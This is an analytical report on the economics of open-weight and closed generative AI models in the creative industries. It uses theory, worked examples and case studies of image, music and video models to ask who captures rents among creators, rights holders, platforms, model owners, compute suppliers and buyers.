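# Open and closed generative AI: who captures the rents of the creative industries

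## What is being divided, and what open and closed mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video in response to a written request. Firms train it on very large collections of existing works, and people use it to make in seconds a book cover, song or film clip that used to take a professional hours or days. The creative industries (publishing, music, film, illustration, photography, games) sell this kind of work. When the work costs less to make, who keeps the difference may depend in part on how people get access to the software. Some firms keep their models on their own computers and control who can use them. Others publish their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them.

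### Rent, and who can take it

In economics, rent is income above the amount needed to keep a person, firm or asset in its present use. A novelist who would go on writing for $30,000 a year but earns $200,000 receives $170,000 in rent. She would write the same books without it, so others can compete for it. Her publisher could cut her royalty, or an online bookshop could raise its commission, and she would keep writing as long as she earned at least $30,000.

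That threshold is often low in the arts. *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries* (Caves, 2006) starts from the observation that artists value the work for its own sake and so accept less than their best job outside the arts would pay. If a novelist could earn $45,000 writing advertisements but would write fiction for as little as $30,000, her rent is whatever she earns from fiction above $30,000. Calling this income rent does not imply that it is undeserved.

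Six kinds of party can end up with some of the $170,000. The novelist keeps it if readers want her in particular and other publishers would take her on. Rights holders, the owners of copyright in existing works, are often labels, publishers or studios rather than the people who made the works. Distribution platforms, the services through which works reach buyers (Spotify, Amazon, a stock-image site), take a commission or set the terms of payment. Generative AI adds the model owner, the firm that trains a model and controls access to it, and gives a larger part to the suppliers of computing power, who sell or rent out the chips. MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace* put the retail value of the 350,000 Nvidia processors that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 at about $10 billion.

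Buyers are the easiest party to overlook. A reader who would have paid $15 for a novel and gets it for $5 is $10 better off, a gain that economists call consumer surplus. No company records this gain as revenue, so a tally of earnings will miss it. Some companies also have more than one role. Google trains models, designs its own AI chips and owns YouTube, so it can earn money from all three.

### Why creative works earn rents

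Suppose a novel costs $50,000 to write, edit and lay out, and each e-book copy costs almost nothing to make. At $10 a copy, the first 5,000 sales cover the $50,000. If the book sells 100,000 copies, the other 95,000 bring in $950,000 at almost no extra cost. If rivals could lawfully copy the file, the price would fall towards the cost of copying, and nobody would recover the $50,000. Copyright prevents this by giving one owner control over copies of that title.

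Copyright does not stop anyone from writing a similar book. Caves calls this property infinite variety. Creators aim for something unique, but they work within shared conventions, and the results are often close substitutes. How many of the possible varieties reach the market depends on the fixed cost of each one compared with what buyers will pay for it. Copying was already cheap, and generative AI lowers this fixed cost by making the first copy cheap too.

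Success is also very hard to predict. Caves borrows Hollywood's slogan that "nobody knows anything" to describe how producers must spend all the money before they learn what buyers will pay. *Staying ahead*, a British report on the creative industries that draws on Caves, goes further, treating creative works as goods whose quality a buyer cannot fully judge even afterwards. Such buyers have reason to rely on familiar names, which makes those names worth money.

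Uncertainty makes rent hard to measure. A publisher might spend $20,000 on each of ten novels, of which nine bring in $5,000 apiece and the tenth brings in $155,000. The ten together earn exactly what they cost, so the publisher earns no rent, even though the hit brings in $135,000 more than it cost. Caves expects roughly this result wherever publishers, labels and galleries compete to pick talent. Artists fare worse. Some never find a publisher or label and lose whatever they spent on training. Some earn enough to repay it. Others get a contract but earn too little rent on their talent to cover the training, so a working musician can receive rent in the strict sense and still lose money by choosing that career.

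Whether it matters that a creator loses rent therefore depends on the period considered. An established novelist keeps writing after losing it, but a student deciding whether to spend ten years learning to write may look at the same figures and do something else. The period also matters for model owners, because a firm that charges far more for an image than it costs to generate may still be recovering what it spent on training. Most published figures are revenues, which are an upper limit on rent.

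### Closed models, open-weight models and the grades between

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts to improve the output. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service, paid or free. An open-weight model, or "open model" for short, is one whose weights others can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

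Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image models, releases both open and closed ones. Its *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) presents a closed model, released on 3 December. Customers send requests over the internet to the company's computers and pay $0.015 or $0.030 for a one-megapixel image, depending on quality. Seven weeks earlier, the company published the weights of a smaller model, which can run on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, according to its *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026). On a top-end card, the smaller model makes an image in about four seconds. The company ranks it above two closed models, one from a competitor and one of its own.

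Music also has both closed and open models. Suno runs a closed, subscription song generator. It launched version 6 in September 2026, and Constantin's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (2026) reported that the company would retire all its earlier models, as it had agreed with Warner Music. Subscribers who prefer an old version therefore cannot keep it. A month earlier, the Chinese company MiniMax had announced Music 3.0, an open-weight model that writes and performs complete songs of up to five minutes. Digital Matters' *MiniMax Music 3.0 Puts a Song Model on Your Own Hardware* (2026) stresses that no company meters its users' output, caps their downloads or changes the terms next quarter.

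In video, the Chinese company Alibaba published the weights of its model Wan 2.2 in July 2025. OpenAI launched the closed model Sora 2 that September, with an invitation-only phone app for the United States and Canada.

Many releases fall between these poles, and the licence usually determines where. Black Forest Labs' *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* lists a version of FLUX under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows any commercial use, and three other models that anyone may download but that businesses must buy a licence to use. Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* set the price in September 2025 at $999 a month for up to 100,000 images and one cent for each image beyond that. A customer that uses its whole allowance pays Black Forest Labs about a cent an image and also pays for the machines that run the model. Black Forest Labs now charges from $0.009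 for an image it generates with Klein on its own computers. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* also require paying customers to report how many images they make and to delete the model when the licence ends. For a business, a model on these terms is technically open but works financially much like a closed one.

How open a MiniMax model is can depend on the user's revenue or location. According to AEmotionStudio's *MiniMax Music 3 — MAESTRO mirror*, anyone may use the song model commercially for free if their product prominently displays its name, but a service with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs MiniMax's permission. EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026) reports that people can download the image model's weights for free, but the licence covers only use outside the United States, the European Union, the United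 Kingdom and South Korea.

Companies can also sell services based on open weights. Black Forest Labs gives away the weights of Klein and sells access to the model for customers who would rather not run it themselves. Outside developers can build on published weights, as AEmotionStudio did when it repackaged MiniMax's song model for an audio workstation that runs offline. In such cases, the party that charges the user need not be the firm that paid for the training.

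*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) rejects the choice between "open" and "closed". It splits AI into eight components, including computing power, data, source code, weights and the people who do the work, and gives each its own scale of openness. This matters here because different parties care about different components. An illustrator who wants a cheap tool needs the weights and a permissive licence. A photographer who suspects that a firm trained on her pictures needs the training data, and open weights may not help her. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry, for example, records no list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev], a downloadable model that businesses must pay to use. For a study of rents, the distinction by weights is still the useful one, because it determines whether every use has to go through the model owner.

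Both open and closed models need computing power. Someone who leaves a subscription for a downloaded model stops paying the model owner and starts paying for a graphics card or a rented server. MiniMax's own version of its song software runs only on Nvidia's chips, though volunteers have adapted it for others. Openness can therefore move money from one supplier to another before any reaches a creator.

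### The rival answers

There are four common answers to the question of who gains. The first is that open tools spread income to small creators. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, urges people to be "owners, not renters" of their AI, and *Dream Machine* (2026), a book by the British practitioners Woodbridge and O'Hare, observes that a teenager with a mid-range graphics card can now approach the surface quality of a full studio's work in 2020. The second is that closed access lets model owners tax creators. Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta's open models by deriding the way Apple taxes developers, and the worry is that a firm controlling the best image or music model could do the same to artists. The third is that openness matters little. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj, whose work MIT Sloan summarises, argue that an open model does not by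 itself dissolve a monopoly when a few firms hold the other scarce things needed to earn money from the technology, such as computing power and private data. In the creative industries, the equivalents are audiences, catalogues and platforms. The fourth, held by many rights holders and artists, is that licensing can return money to the owners of the works on which the models were trained. *Dream Machine* reports that 88% of those who answered a British government consultation through its online portal wanted AI companies to license works in every case, while 3% backed the government's preferred scheme, under which owners would have to opt out.

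None of these positions is backed by proof. Mozilla's argument concerns developers and companies that run software. It does not establish that a songwriter with a free tool will earn more, since every other songwriter has the tool too. Zuckerberg was talking about an app store and had a commercial interest in the comparison. The consultation's respondents were self-selected, and their answers are evidence of what creators want but not of what licensing would pay them.

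The disagreement is mostly about which input stays scarce once making a work is cheap. If good models are scarce, their owners can charge for them, and publishing the weights should shift rent to users. If attention is scarce, rent goes to whoever holds it, and the choice between open and closed changes little beyond the price of a tool. Woodbridge and O'Hare are enthusiastic about cheap graphics cards, but they come close to this second view, expecting that only taste, intent and authenticity will still command a price. The licensing answer depends on the law and on having someone to sign the contract. A rights holder can bargain far more easily with one company that runs a closed service than with thousands of people who have downloaded a model. More than one answer can hold at once, and the right mix may differ between a stock photograph and a hit song.

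A clean test would give similar creators an open tool in one market and a closed tool in another, then track their incomes. No known study does this, so this report relies on indirect evidence. It draws in turn on economic theory; the history of television, home recording and music streaming; studies of markets that generative AI has already entered; the prices and revenues of open and closed models; and the contracts and lawsuits that now divide the income.

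## Theory: how wider reach and cheaper production change creators' pay

Long before generative AI, economists had a theory linking very unequal pay in the arts to inventions such as recording and broadcasting, which let one performer reach far more people. Other inventions, such as home recording equipment and self-publishing, let far more people make and sell work. Models of these two changes make nearly opposite predictions about who gains, and generative AI resembles both changes in some ways.

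### Wider reach and the superstar effect

Sherwin Rosen's 1981 article "The Economics of Superstars" explains how wider reach changes performers' pay. The theory requires performers to be imperfect substitutes, meaning that an audience would not accept two mediocre tenors in place of one great one. Reproduction must also be cheap, so that the great tenor can sing for another thousand people at little extra cost. Before recording, he could fill one hall a night, and lesser tenors sang for everyone else. Once he could sell records, listeners in every town could choose him. Small differences in talent or popularity then produce very large differences in income, which economists call the superstar effect.

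Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, states the theory as a formula. Each theatre hires one performer and takes in revenue

Y = π(st)^(1/φ)

where t is the performer's talent, s is the size of the market the theatre serves and π is the price of the output. The number φ describes how fast costs rise with scale. A technology that makes large audiences cheaper to serve lowers φ.

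Suppose two performers work in theatres of equal size and one is 10% more talented. When φ is 1, her theatre takes in 10% more than the other's. If φ falls to 0.2 and neither performer's talent changes, the exponent is 5, and her theatre takes in 61% more because 1.1 to the power of 5 is 1.61. When φ is 0.1, it takes in 159% more.

The theatres would not stay equal in size for long. Talent is worth more in front of a larger audience, so the largest theatres outbid the others for the best performers. If the more talented performer also gets a market 10% larger, that performer brings in 21% more revenue when φ is 1 and 159% more when φ is 0.2.

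Koenig's model also divides the revenue between the performer and the theatre. The performer's share is b/(a + b), where a describes how unequal the theatres are and b how unequal the talents are. She gets half when a equals b, and a quarter when a is three times b. In a market with a few enormous theatres and many singers of similar ability, the theatre owners would therefore keep most of the revenue. The model applies only loosely to a platform such as Spotify, because Spotify carries everyone at once and each of Koenig's theatres hires one performer.

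When φ falls in this model, more performers earn very high incomes. The increase is larger at higher income levels, so the highest earners pull away from the merely well paid. Mid-paid jobs become scarcer because the stars serve part of the audience that used to support those jobs. At the bottom, low-paid work grows or performers leave the profession. Koenig found this pattern among American entertainers when local television stations opened.

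### Stars without better talent

Rosen's two conditions may not be enough to make a star rich. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, points out that one of several equally good singers might still serve the whole market, because she could spread the cost of a recording over more buyers. But the others could replace her at any moment, so she could charge only enough to cover her costs. A singer far better than the rest would usually earn most by charging a high price to a limited audience. To be both hugely popular and hugely rich, a singer must be better than her rivals, but not by too much.

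Adler illustrates the problem with a simplified version of an example by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot. Two listeners would each pay $1 to hear singer A and $2 to hear singer B. Without recording, each singer performs for one listener, and B earns $2. Now suppose copies cost nothing to make. If B charges $1.50, A can take both customers by charging 25 cents, because each listener then gains 75 cents by buying from A and only 50 cents by buying from B. B has to drop her price to $1, so she sells two copies and still earns $2. This result depends on there being as many singers as listeners. With 1,000 listeners and the same two singers, B would sell 1,000 copies at $1. But her price still could not exceed the extra amount listeners would pay to hear her instead of the next-best singer, however many people she reached.

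Adler's own explanation, first published in 1985, does not depend on differences in talent. People enjoy music more when they know more about it, and they learn by listening, reading and talking to friends. It is easier to find friends to talk to about a popular singer, so listeners gain from choosing the singer others have chosen. Among many equally gifted singers, one gets slightly more listeners by chance, and her lead grows as it attracts others. Singers try to improve their chances with publicity, and some have paid disc jockeys to play their records.

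In Rosen's theory, a newcomer as talented as the star can take her audience by charging less, so the star's rent is not safe. In Adler's theory the rent is safe, because the newcomer does not offer the shared culture that comes with the star and so cannot take her audience even at a lower price.

*The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) models the effect of popularity, though for software rather than music. When buyers reconsider what to use, the chance that they pick a product is proportional to w·x^r, where w is the product's own appeal, x its current audience and r the strength of the pull of popularity. If r is below 1, audiences settle at sizes proportional to w^(1/(1 − r)). A product with 10% more appeal then gets a 61% larger audience at r = 0.8 and a 159% larger one at r = 0.9. Cheap reproduction produced the same gaps above, so a researcher cannot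 tell from very unequal incomes alone whether popularity or cheap reproduction caused them.

The rule also separates Rosen's theory from Adler's. When r is below 1, equally appealing products end up with equal audiences, whatever their early luck. At r = 1 an early lead lasts, and above 1 it grows, which is Adler's case. Catovic simulates 1,000 products and reports that the top 1% of them hold 4.8% of attention when r is 0 and 62.7% when r is 1. The formula implies that concentration rises with r, but the sizes are doubtful, because the settings listed for the simulation imply a share of about 9% when r is 0.

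Adler takes another reason for audiences to prefer known names from a 1988 article by Glenn MacDonald. In MacDonald's model, performers differ only in how often they perform well. Many try, and those who perform badly drop out, so a ticket to see a survivor is safer than one to see a beginner. A track record therefore raises a performer's pay in its own right, and a tool that helps a beginner make a good song does not give the beginner a track record.

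### More works, and more good ones

The other kind of technical change lowers the entry cost, the cost of making a work and putting it on sale. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, consider what happens when this cost falls and nobody can tell in advance which works will succeed.

Suppose the cost of bringing a novel to market falls from $50,000 to $10,000. If publishers could forecast revenue perfectly, they would already have published every novel that would bring in more than $50,000. The lower cost would add only novels that bring in between $10,000 and $50,000, so readers would gain some modest books but no hits. In practice, forecasts can be too high or too low. A novel that publishers expected to bring in $20,000 may bring in $500,000, and they would not have published it at the old cost.

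Aguiar and Waldfogel liken cheaper production to taking more draws from an urn. If one novel in a hundred becomes a hit and nobody can predict which, 100 novels contain one hit on average and 300 contain three. Most of the extra novels join the long tail of works that each sell little, but a few become best sellers. As evidence that success is hard to predict, Aguiar and Waldfogel note that a growing share of best-selling records are ones that major labels passed over and independent labels released. They estimate that listeners gained far more from the extra recorded music than they would have if success were perfectly predictable.

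AI may also lower the average quality of books as their number grows, because it could help unskilled people write poor ones. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, illustrate this by comparing 200,000 books whose qualities follow a bell curve with one million books from the same curve shifted down by half a standard deviation. The number of good books, those more than two standard deviations above the old average, rises from about 4,550 to about 6,210. The number of exceptional books, those more than three standard deviations above it, falls from about 270 to about 233.

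That last result depends on the bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) reviews research finding that returns to films, artworks and academic papers have much heavier tails. If quality is also heavy-tailed, a fivefold increase in the number of books can outweigh a lower average even among the very best books. Liang and Lu also cite an argument that creators who use AI as a tool may produce more variable work, which would have the same effect. Neither point is based on observing AI's effects.

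### More titles for the same buyers

More works also mean more rivals for each one. Economists often use a formula called the logit to describe how buyers choose among them. Each option has a weight, and a buyer picks it with a probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

Suppose there are 100 titles, each with a weight of 0.01, and that buying nothing has a weight of 1. The weights add up to 2, so 50% of potential buyers buy a title, and each title sells to 0.5% of them. With 300 titles, the weights add up to 4, so 75% buy a title, but each title sells to only 0.25%. Total sales rise by half, while sales per title fall by half.

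This fall in income per work is called dilution, and it happens when the number of works grows faster than spending on them. The 200 new titles sell to 50% of potential buyers. Half of these buyers would otherwise have bought nothing, and the other half would have bought one of the original 100 titles. Buyers as a group are better off. Their consumer surplus, which in the plain logit is proportional to the logarithm of the sum of the weights, doubles.

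The size of the loss depends on how many people were buying nothing. If buying nothing had a weight of 100, tripling the titles would almost triple total sales and cut sales per title by only 2%. If everyone was already buying a title, tripling the titles would cut sales per title by two-thirds. Music streaming seems close to the second case. Woodbridge and O'Hare note that Deezer receives 75,000 AI tracks a day, while its listeners have no more waking hours than in 2016.

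The plain logit also implies that a new cookbook takes sales from crime novels and other cookbooks at the same rate. In practice, though, a flood of AI travel guides should hurt travel-guide writers first, and it may have little effect on many novelists.

Catovic uses the same formula and also assumes that people keep entering as long as they expect a profit. Entry stops when the average title earns just enough to cover its entry cost. If a novel sells for $10, a fall in that cost from $50,000 to $10,000 lowers average sales from 5,000 copies to 1,000. Faster growth in demand does not help the average author, because it draws in more authors until average sales return to 1,000 copies. The average rent stays at zero however cheap the tool becomes.

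The average combines gains for some creators with losses for others. Suppose that cheaper entry halves every novelist's sales, while the price stays at $10 and the cost of producing a novel falls from $50,000 to $10,000. A novelist who used to sell 100,000 copies sees her profit fall from $950,000 to $490,000. One who used to sell 8,000 copies still makes $30,000, because the lower cost makes up for the lost sales. One who could have sold only 4,000 copies would have lost $10,000, so she would not have published. She now sells 2,000 and makes $10,000. Cheaper entry by itself therefore shifts rent from established successes to readers and newcomers, which is the reverse of the superstar effect.

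### Which change generative AI resembles

Generative AI mainly lowers the entry cost, since copies were already cheap. But a studio that uses AI to dub a film into twenty languages, for example, reaches a wider audience with the same performance, and φ falls for that studio.

AI may also narrow the differences in skill between creators. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes larger gains from AI among people whose creative performance was lower. *Verified, not generated* (2026), which compares studies from several occupations, finds that AI narrows differences when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or when it does the task reliably. A customer-support assistant trained on the conversations of the most successful agents, for example, helped novices most. AI widens differences or does harm when users have to judge which of its suggestions to accept. Entrepreneurs in Kenya,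 for instance, had to decide which parts of its open-ended advice to act on.

Creative work contains tasks of both kinds. An image model can draw a hand with five fingers for a novice, but choosing the best of a hundred generated covers is closer to what the Kenyan entrepreneurs had to do. The evidence is also short-term, while creators build an audience over a career. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) notes that existing studies observe tasks over weeks or months and that none follows careers.

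If AI does level skills, the effect on top earners depends on why they are stars. In Koenig's formula, with φ at 0.1, cutting a 10% talent edge to 5% shrinks the revenue gap from 159% to 63%. In the example of the two singers, if AI raises what listeners would pay for A from $1 to $1.80, B can charge no more than 20 cents, and listeners keep the difference. If Adler is right, levelling has much less effect, because audiences were already following the star's popularity.

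Levelling and crowding can also reduce pay together. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) estimates that the wage gain from exposure to generative AI shrinks as workers' education rises and becomes a loss for those with a master's degree or more. The effect is positive in occupational niches with little competition and sharply negative in the most crowded ones. These estimates cover wages across a city's economy, and royalties and commissions may behave differently. Crowding should matter at least as much in the arts, where anyone with a laptop can enter.

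### The hollow middle

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, build a model with cheap production, scarce attention and a ceiling on the quality of AI work. They conclude that AI hollows out the middle of the creative professions.

In the model, a creator works either entirely by hand or entirely with AI. By hand, quality depends on skill, and better work costs more to make. With AI, the cost is 5% of the human cost, quality cannot exceed 65% of the human level, and the creator's skill makes no difference. Consider an illustrator whose handmade pictures have a quality of 0.70. They are barely better than AI pictures at 0.65 but cost many times as much to make. Few buyers will pay enough extra to cover that cost, so she switches to AI or gives up. Illustrators whose work is far above 0.65 can still charge enough to carry on by hand. The market ends up with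 cheap AI pictures and expensive handmade ones, but none with a quality just above 0.65.

Zhang and Zhang's numbers for this version show smaller effects than their conclusion suggests. Before AI, human creators sell to 14.4% of potential buyers at a price of 2.32. Afterwards, they sell to 12.8% at 2.00, and AI work sells to another 35.4% at 1.10. Human revenue falls by about 23%. Most of the people who buy AI work bought nothing before.

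The collapse comes from a separate simulation with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. The creators learn by trial and error, retrain slowly and leave when their savings run out. Nearly all have stopped working by around period 60 of 200. About 18% of the original number eventually re-establish themselves by moving from technical skill to creative skill.

The 18% comes from a search for parameter values at which some human creators survive and others do not, so it is not a forecast. Zhang and Zhang penalised settings in which everyone left early. They based the other values on rough facts about the AI market in late 2025 and did not fit the model to the sales or incomes of real creators. The theory also does not explain why the least skilled creators leave while slightly better ones adopt AI. Profit from AI does not depend on skill in the model, so if AI is profitable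 for one of these creators, it is profitable for all of them. The model makes a hollow middle plausible, but the result depends on its assumptions.

The most important assumption is that AI makes every user equally good. If a trained illustrator instead writes better instructions, notices errors and repaints the parts the software got wrong, she can sell work of quality 0.70 or 0.80 made at a fraction of the old cost, which fills the gap in the middle of the quality range. Evidence that AI sometimes rewards judgement supports this alternative.

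The assumption that the ceiling on AI quality is fixed matters almost as much. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that AI wrote at an expert level after fine-tuning (further training) on high-quality books. If the ceiling keeps rising, creators who looked safe at 0.80 will end up just above it, and losses will spread upwards from the middle. If AI matched the best human work, people would have no expensive segment to retreat to unless buyers cared who made the work. The model omits that preference and the pull of popularity that Adler describes, either of which could protect a creator of middling skill with a loyal audience. More creators would also survive the transition if they retrained faster or had larger savings.

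Zhang and Zhang emphasise congestion, the idea that each AI work makes everything else harder to find. In their equations, though, congestion lowers the value of every purchase by the same amount, so it does not affect the choice between human and AI work, and the hollow middle would appear without it. It does affect overall welfare, which keeps rising with the amount of AI work if buyers are not very sensitive to congestion, but rises and then falls if they are more sensitive. Aguiar and Waldfogel give a reason for optimism from music, where a personalised online station can try a new song on the few listeners most likely to enjoy it, while a radio station has to use up the time of thousands.

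In Zhang and Zhang's results, AI work that costs 0.05 to make sells for 1.10 and brings in more revenue than all the human work. This assumes few sellers, because a margin that wide could not last otherwise. Open models of equal quality should push the price down towards the cost, and human creators would then compete with even cheaper AI work. The theories of Rosen, Adler and Catovic do not model the tool's owner, so what a creator pays for software is part of the entry cost, whoever receives it.

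### Predictions for the top, the middle and the bottom

Each account implies a different pattern in creators' incomes.

| Change | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider reach (Koenig) | Incomes rise, and most at the very top | Fewer mid-paid jobs | More low-paid work, or people leave |
| Cheaper entry, success hard to predict (Aguiar and Waldfogel; Catovic) | Established hits lose sales and some newcomers become hits | Sales per title fall, and lower costs offset part of the loss | Many more titles, most of which earn little |
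| AI narrows differences in skill | Stars lose rent if it came from talent and keep it if it came from popularity | More rivals of similar quality | Beginners' work improves, but their pay rises only until others catch up |
| AI stuck below good human work (Zhang and Zhang) | Prices fall somewhat, and human creators remain | Creators just above the AI's ceiling switch to AI or leave | AI work replaces human work |

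A shrinking middle is not enough to distinguish wider reach from capped AI, since both produce one. Top incomes are more informative because they should rise sharply if AI works as television did, and fall somewhat if it works as Zhang and Zhang suppose. The number of people selling work is also useful evidence, because wider reach drives performers out while cheaper entry brings them in.

Cheaper production may affect who earns the most, as well as how much they earn. If success is mostly random, unfamiliar names should appear among the best sellers. The same names should stay there if audiences follow popularity, even as the number of competent rivals grows.

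Where AI has cut creators' costs, revenue figures alone would mislead about their welfare. A survey of revenues would show the novelist whose sales fell from 8,000 copies to 4,000 as having lost half her income, though her profit had not changed. A freelance illustrator's case is different because her main input is her own time. If she sells half as many pictures at the old price, she is worse off unless AI saves her enough hours and someone will pay her for them.

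## Theory: how openness changes what the tool's owner can charge

When an AI model saves an illustrator $400 on a picture, that $400 can end up with her, with her client or with the model owner. The owner's share depends on what she could use instead.

### The most a creator will pay

Suppose the illustrator sells a commissioned picture for $1,000. Drawing it by hand takes time that she values at $600, so she earns $400 in rent. With an image model she spends only $200 worth of time. If one firm controls the only such model, it can charge her up to $400 a picture. At that fee she still earns $400 in rent, so she gains nothing from the model. If running the model costs the firm $20 a picture, the firm gains $380.

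Now suppose someone publishes the weights of a weaker model that saves her $300 of time and costs her $20 to run, leaving her $280 better off than drawing by hand. The closed model saves her $400, so she will pay at most $120 for it, because at any higher fee she would do better with the open one. Her rent rises from $400 to $680, and the closed firm's gain falls from $380 to $100. If the open model is as good as the closed one, the fee falls towards the $20 running cost and she earns $780.

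The closed firm lowers its fee because she could switch to the open model, even if she never does. An open model that few people use can therefore greatly reduce model owners' revenue, and figures on its use will understate its effect.

In practice a firm rarely knows what each customer saves, and it usually posts one price. Suppose a model costs $20 per picture to run, and four illustrators would save $400, $300, $200 and $100 on a picture by using it. A sole owner earns most by charging $300, which brings in $560 after running costs. The first illustrator keeps $100 of her saving and the second breaks even. The other two go on drawing by hand, although the model would save them far more than it costs to run. If an equally good open model is available, all four use it, and the total saving after running costs rises from $660 to $920. In this example, openness moves $560 from the owner to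 the illustrators and creates $260 of new gains.

### When rivals have the same tool

So far only one illustrator has used the model to compete for the commission. Her rivals can use it too, and the result depends on why she could charge $1,000 when others would have drawn the picture for the $600 it cost them. Suppose the client likes her work and would pay $1,000 for her picture but only $600 for a rival's. Her $400 of rent is the extra amount the client would pay for her picture.

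If everyone has a good open model, the rivals' costs fall to $220, and competition among them brings their price down to $220 as well. The client can now get a picture worth $600 to him for $220, which leaves him $380 better off. To keep him, she must offer an equally good deal, so she cuts her price to $620. Her own costs are $220, so she earns $400, the same as before anyone had AI, and the client receives the whole saving.

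| Who uses AI | Models available | Model owner gains | Illustrator earns | Client gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only she does | One closed model | $380 | $400 | $0 |
| Only she does | Closed, and a weaker open one | $100 | $680 | $0 |
| Only she does | Closed, and an equal open one | $0 | $780 | $0 |
| Her rivals do too | One closed model | $380 | $400 | $0 |
| Her rivals do too | Closed, and a weaker open one | $100 | $400 | $280 |
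| Her rivals do too | Closed, and an equal open one | $0 | $400 | $380 |

Each row adds up to $780. Opening the model moves rent away from its owner in every case, but who receives that rent depends on competition among illustrators. Competition passes it to the client, and an illustrator keeps it only if her rivals cannot offer a substitute. For example, if the picture is the next cover in a series built on a character she owns, the client cannot use a cheaper picture from someone else, so he still pays $1,000 and she earns $780.

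The tool may also make the rivals' pictures as good as hers. With an open model, the price then drops to $220, she earns nothing beyond the value of her time, and the client gains $780. Now suppose the model is closed and has a sole owner, she is fully booked, and amateurs who cannot draw can use the model to make a $1,000 picture with $200 worth of their time. Because they could not make the picture by hand, the owner could charge them up to $800 and so collect the rent her skill used to earn.

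Someone outside the bargain may also hold the scarce thing. Suppose clients find illustrators only through one online marketplace, which charges every seller $380 a picture. The marketplace then takes the place of the closed model's owner. Even with a free and excellent model, the rivals' costs are back at $600 and she can again ask $1,000.

### Teece on who profits from an invention

The marketplace example follows a pattern that the economist David Teece described in a 1986 article. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that article, explains why inventors often earn little from inventions that enrich other firms. One of its cases is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complex machine, and EMI had no organisation to provide them. General Electric and Technicare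 had such organisations, and they could copy the scanner's essential features. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. The collapse of its scanner business drove EMI into a takeover in the same year that its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention.

Teece explains such outcomes with two ideas. Appropriability is how easily an innovator can stop others from copying. It is tight for the Coca-Cola syrup formula, which is secret, and loose for a mathematical method that anyone can read and apply. Complementary assets are the other things a firm needs to make money from the innovation, such as factories, marketing and repair services. Some are generic and easy to hire, like the equipment for making running shoes. Others are specialised, meaning that the innovation depends on the asset or the asset on the innovation. Teece calls them cospecialised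 when each depends on the other, as Mazda's rotary engine and its repair shops did.

An innovator whose product is hard to copy has time to buy, build or hire whatever else it needs. If copying is easy and another firm controls a specialised asset, that firm is in the stronger position, and in the rare case of a complete monopoly it could take all the profit. In the mid-1980s, many personal computer manufacturers were competing for retail shelf space, and Teece quotes an industry participant as saying that "the point of distribution is where the profit and the power are."

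A firm that keeps its weights secret tries to keep appropriability tight, while one that publishes them chooses to loosen it. The user of an open model then needs other assets. Her laptop is generic, but her name, characters and access to clients are not, and in the commission example they determine how much she earns. *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy* (Teece, 2018) makes the same point about open-source deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. Because anyone can use it, a company that builds on it needs valuable complements, such as large amounts of good data and a distinct product.

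Teece notes that his 1986 framework dealt with new products and left out creative output. It therefore fits the market for image models better than the market for images, where copyright covers an artist's exact picture but not a similar one.

### Why open models may not break up the market

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024), in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply Teece's ideas to the companies that make AI models. They expect a few large firms to dominate, and they think the debate about openness distracts from the reason. Knowledge of how to build a model spreads as engineers change jobs and researchers publish, and patents do little to stop it. The complementary assets are harder to come by. They list six:

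- the computing equipment for training
- the capacity to run a model for millions of users
- safety testing and governance
- benchmarks that measure performance
- training data that is not public
- feedback from users, which may improve later versions

Publishing a model does not give outsiders the equipment or data needed to train its successor. Meta could publish every version of Llama, its family of language models, and still decide alone how to train the next one. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with synthetic insulin. Patents on the formulations expired more than two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate sales through their brands and distribution.

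The leak of Meta's Llama model provided something close to a test of openness. In early 2023 Meta began taking requests for access to Llama, and a week later someone posted its weights online. Developers immediately built on them, and by the end of the year 30% of new language models from startups and academic groups were derived from Llama. Outsiders could clearly improve a good model once they had its weights, but many people still adopted the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that open models may support a varied fringe of small developers around a core of a few large firms.

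Their remedies target the scarce assets. They want a neutral body to measure how good models are. This would matter in the commission example, because the open model limits the fee only if the illustrator knows that it works. They also suggest that public funders negotiate shared access to computing power, and that applications work with several models so that users can switch. They want courts and agencies to settle quickly whether firms may train on copyrighted works, because a rule requiring licences could leave only rich firms able to train models. They think the best hope for open AI may be a single "rogue" technology giant that publishes its models to weaken its competitors.

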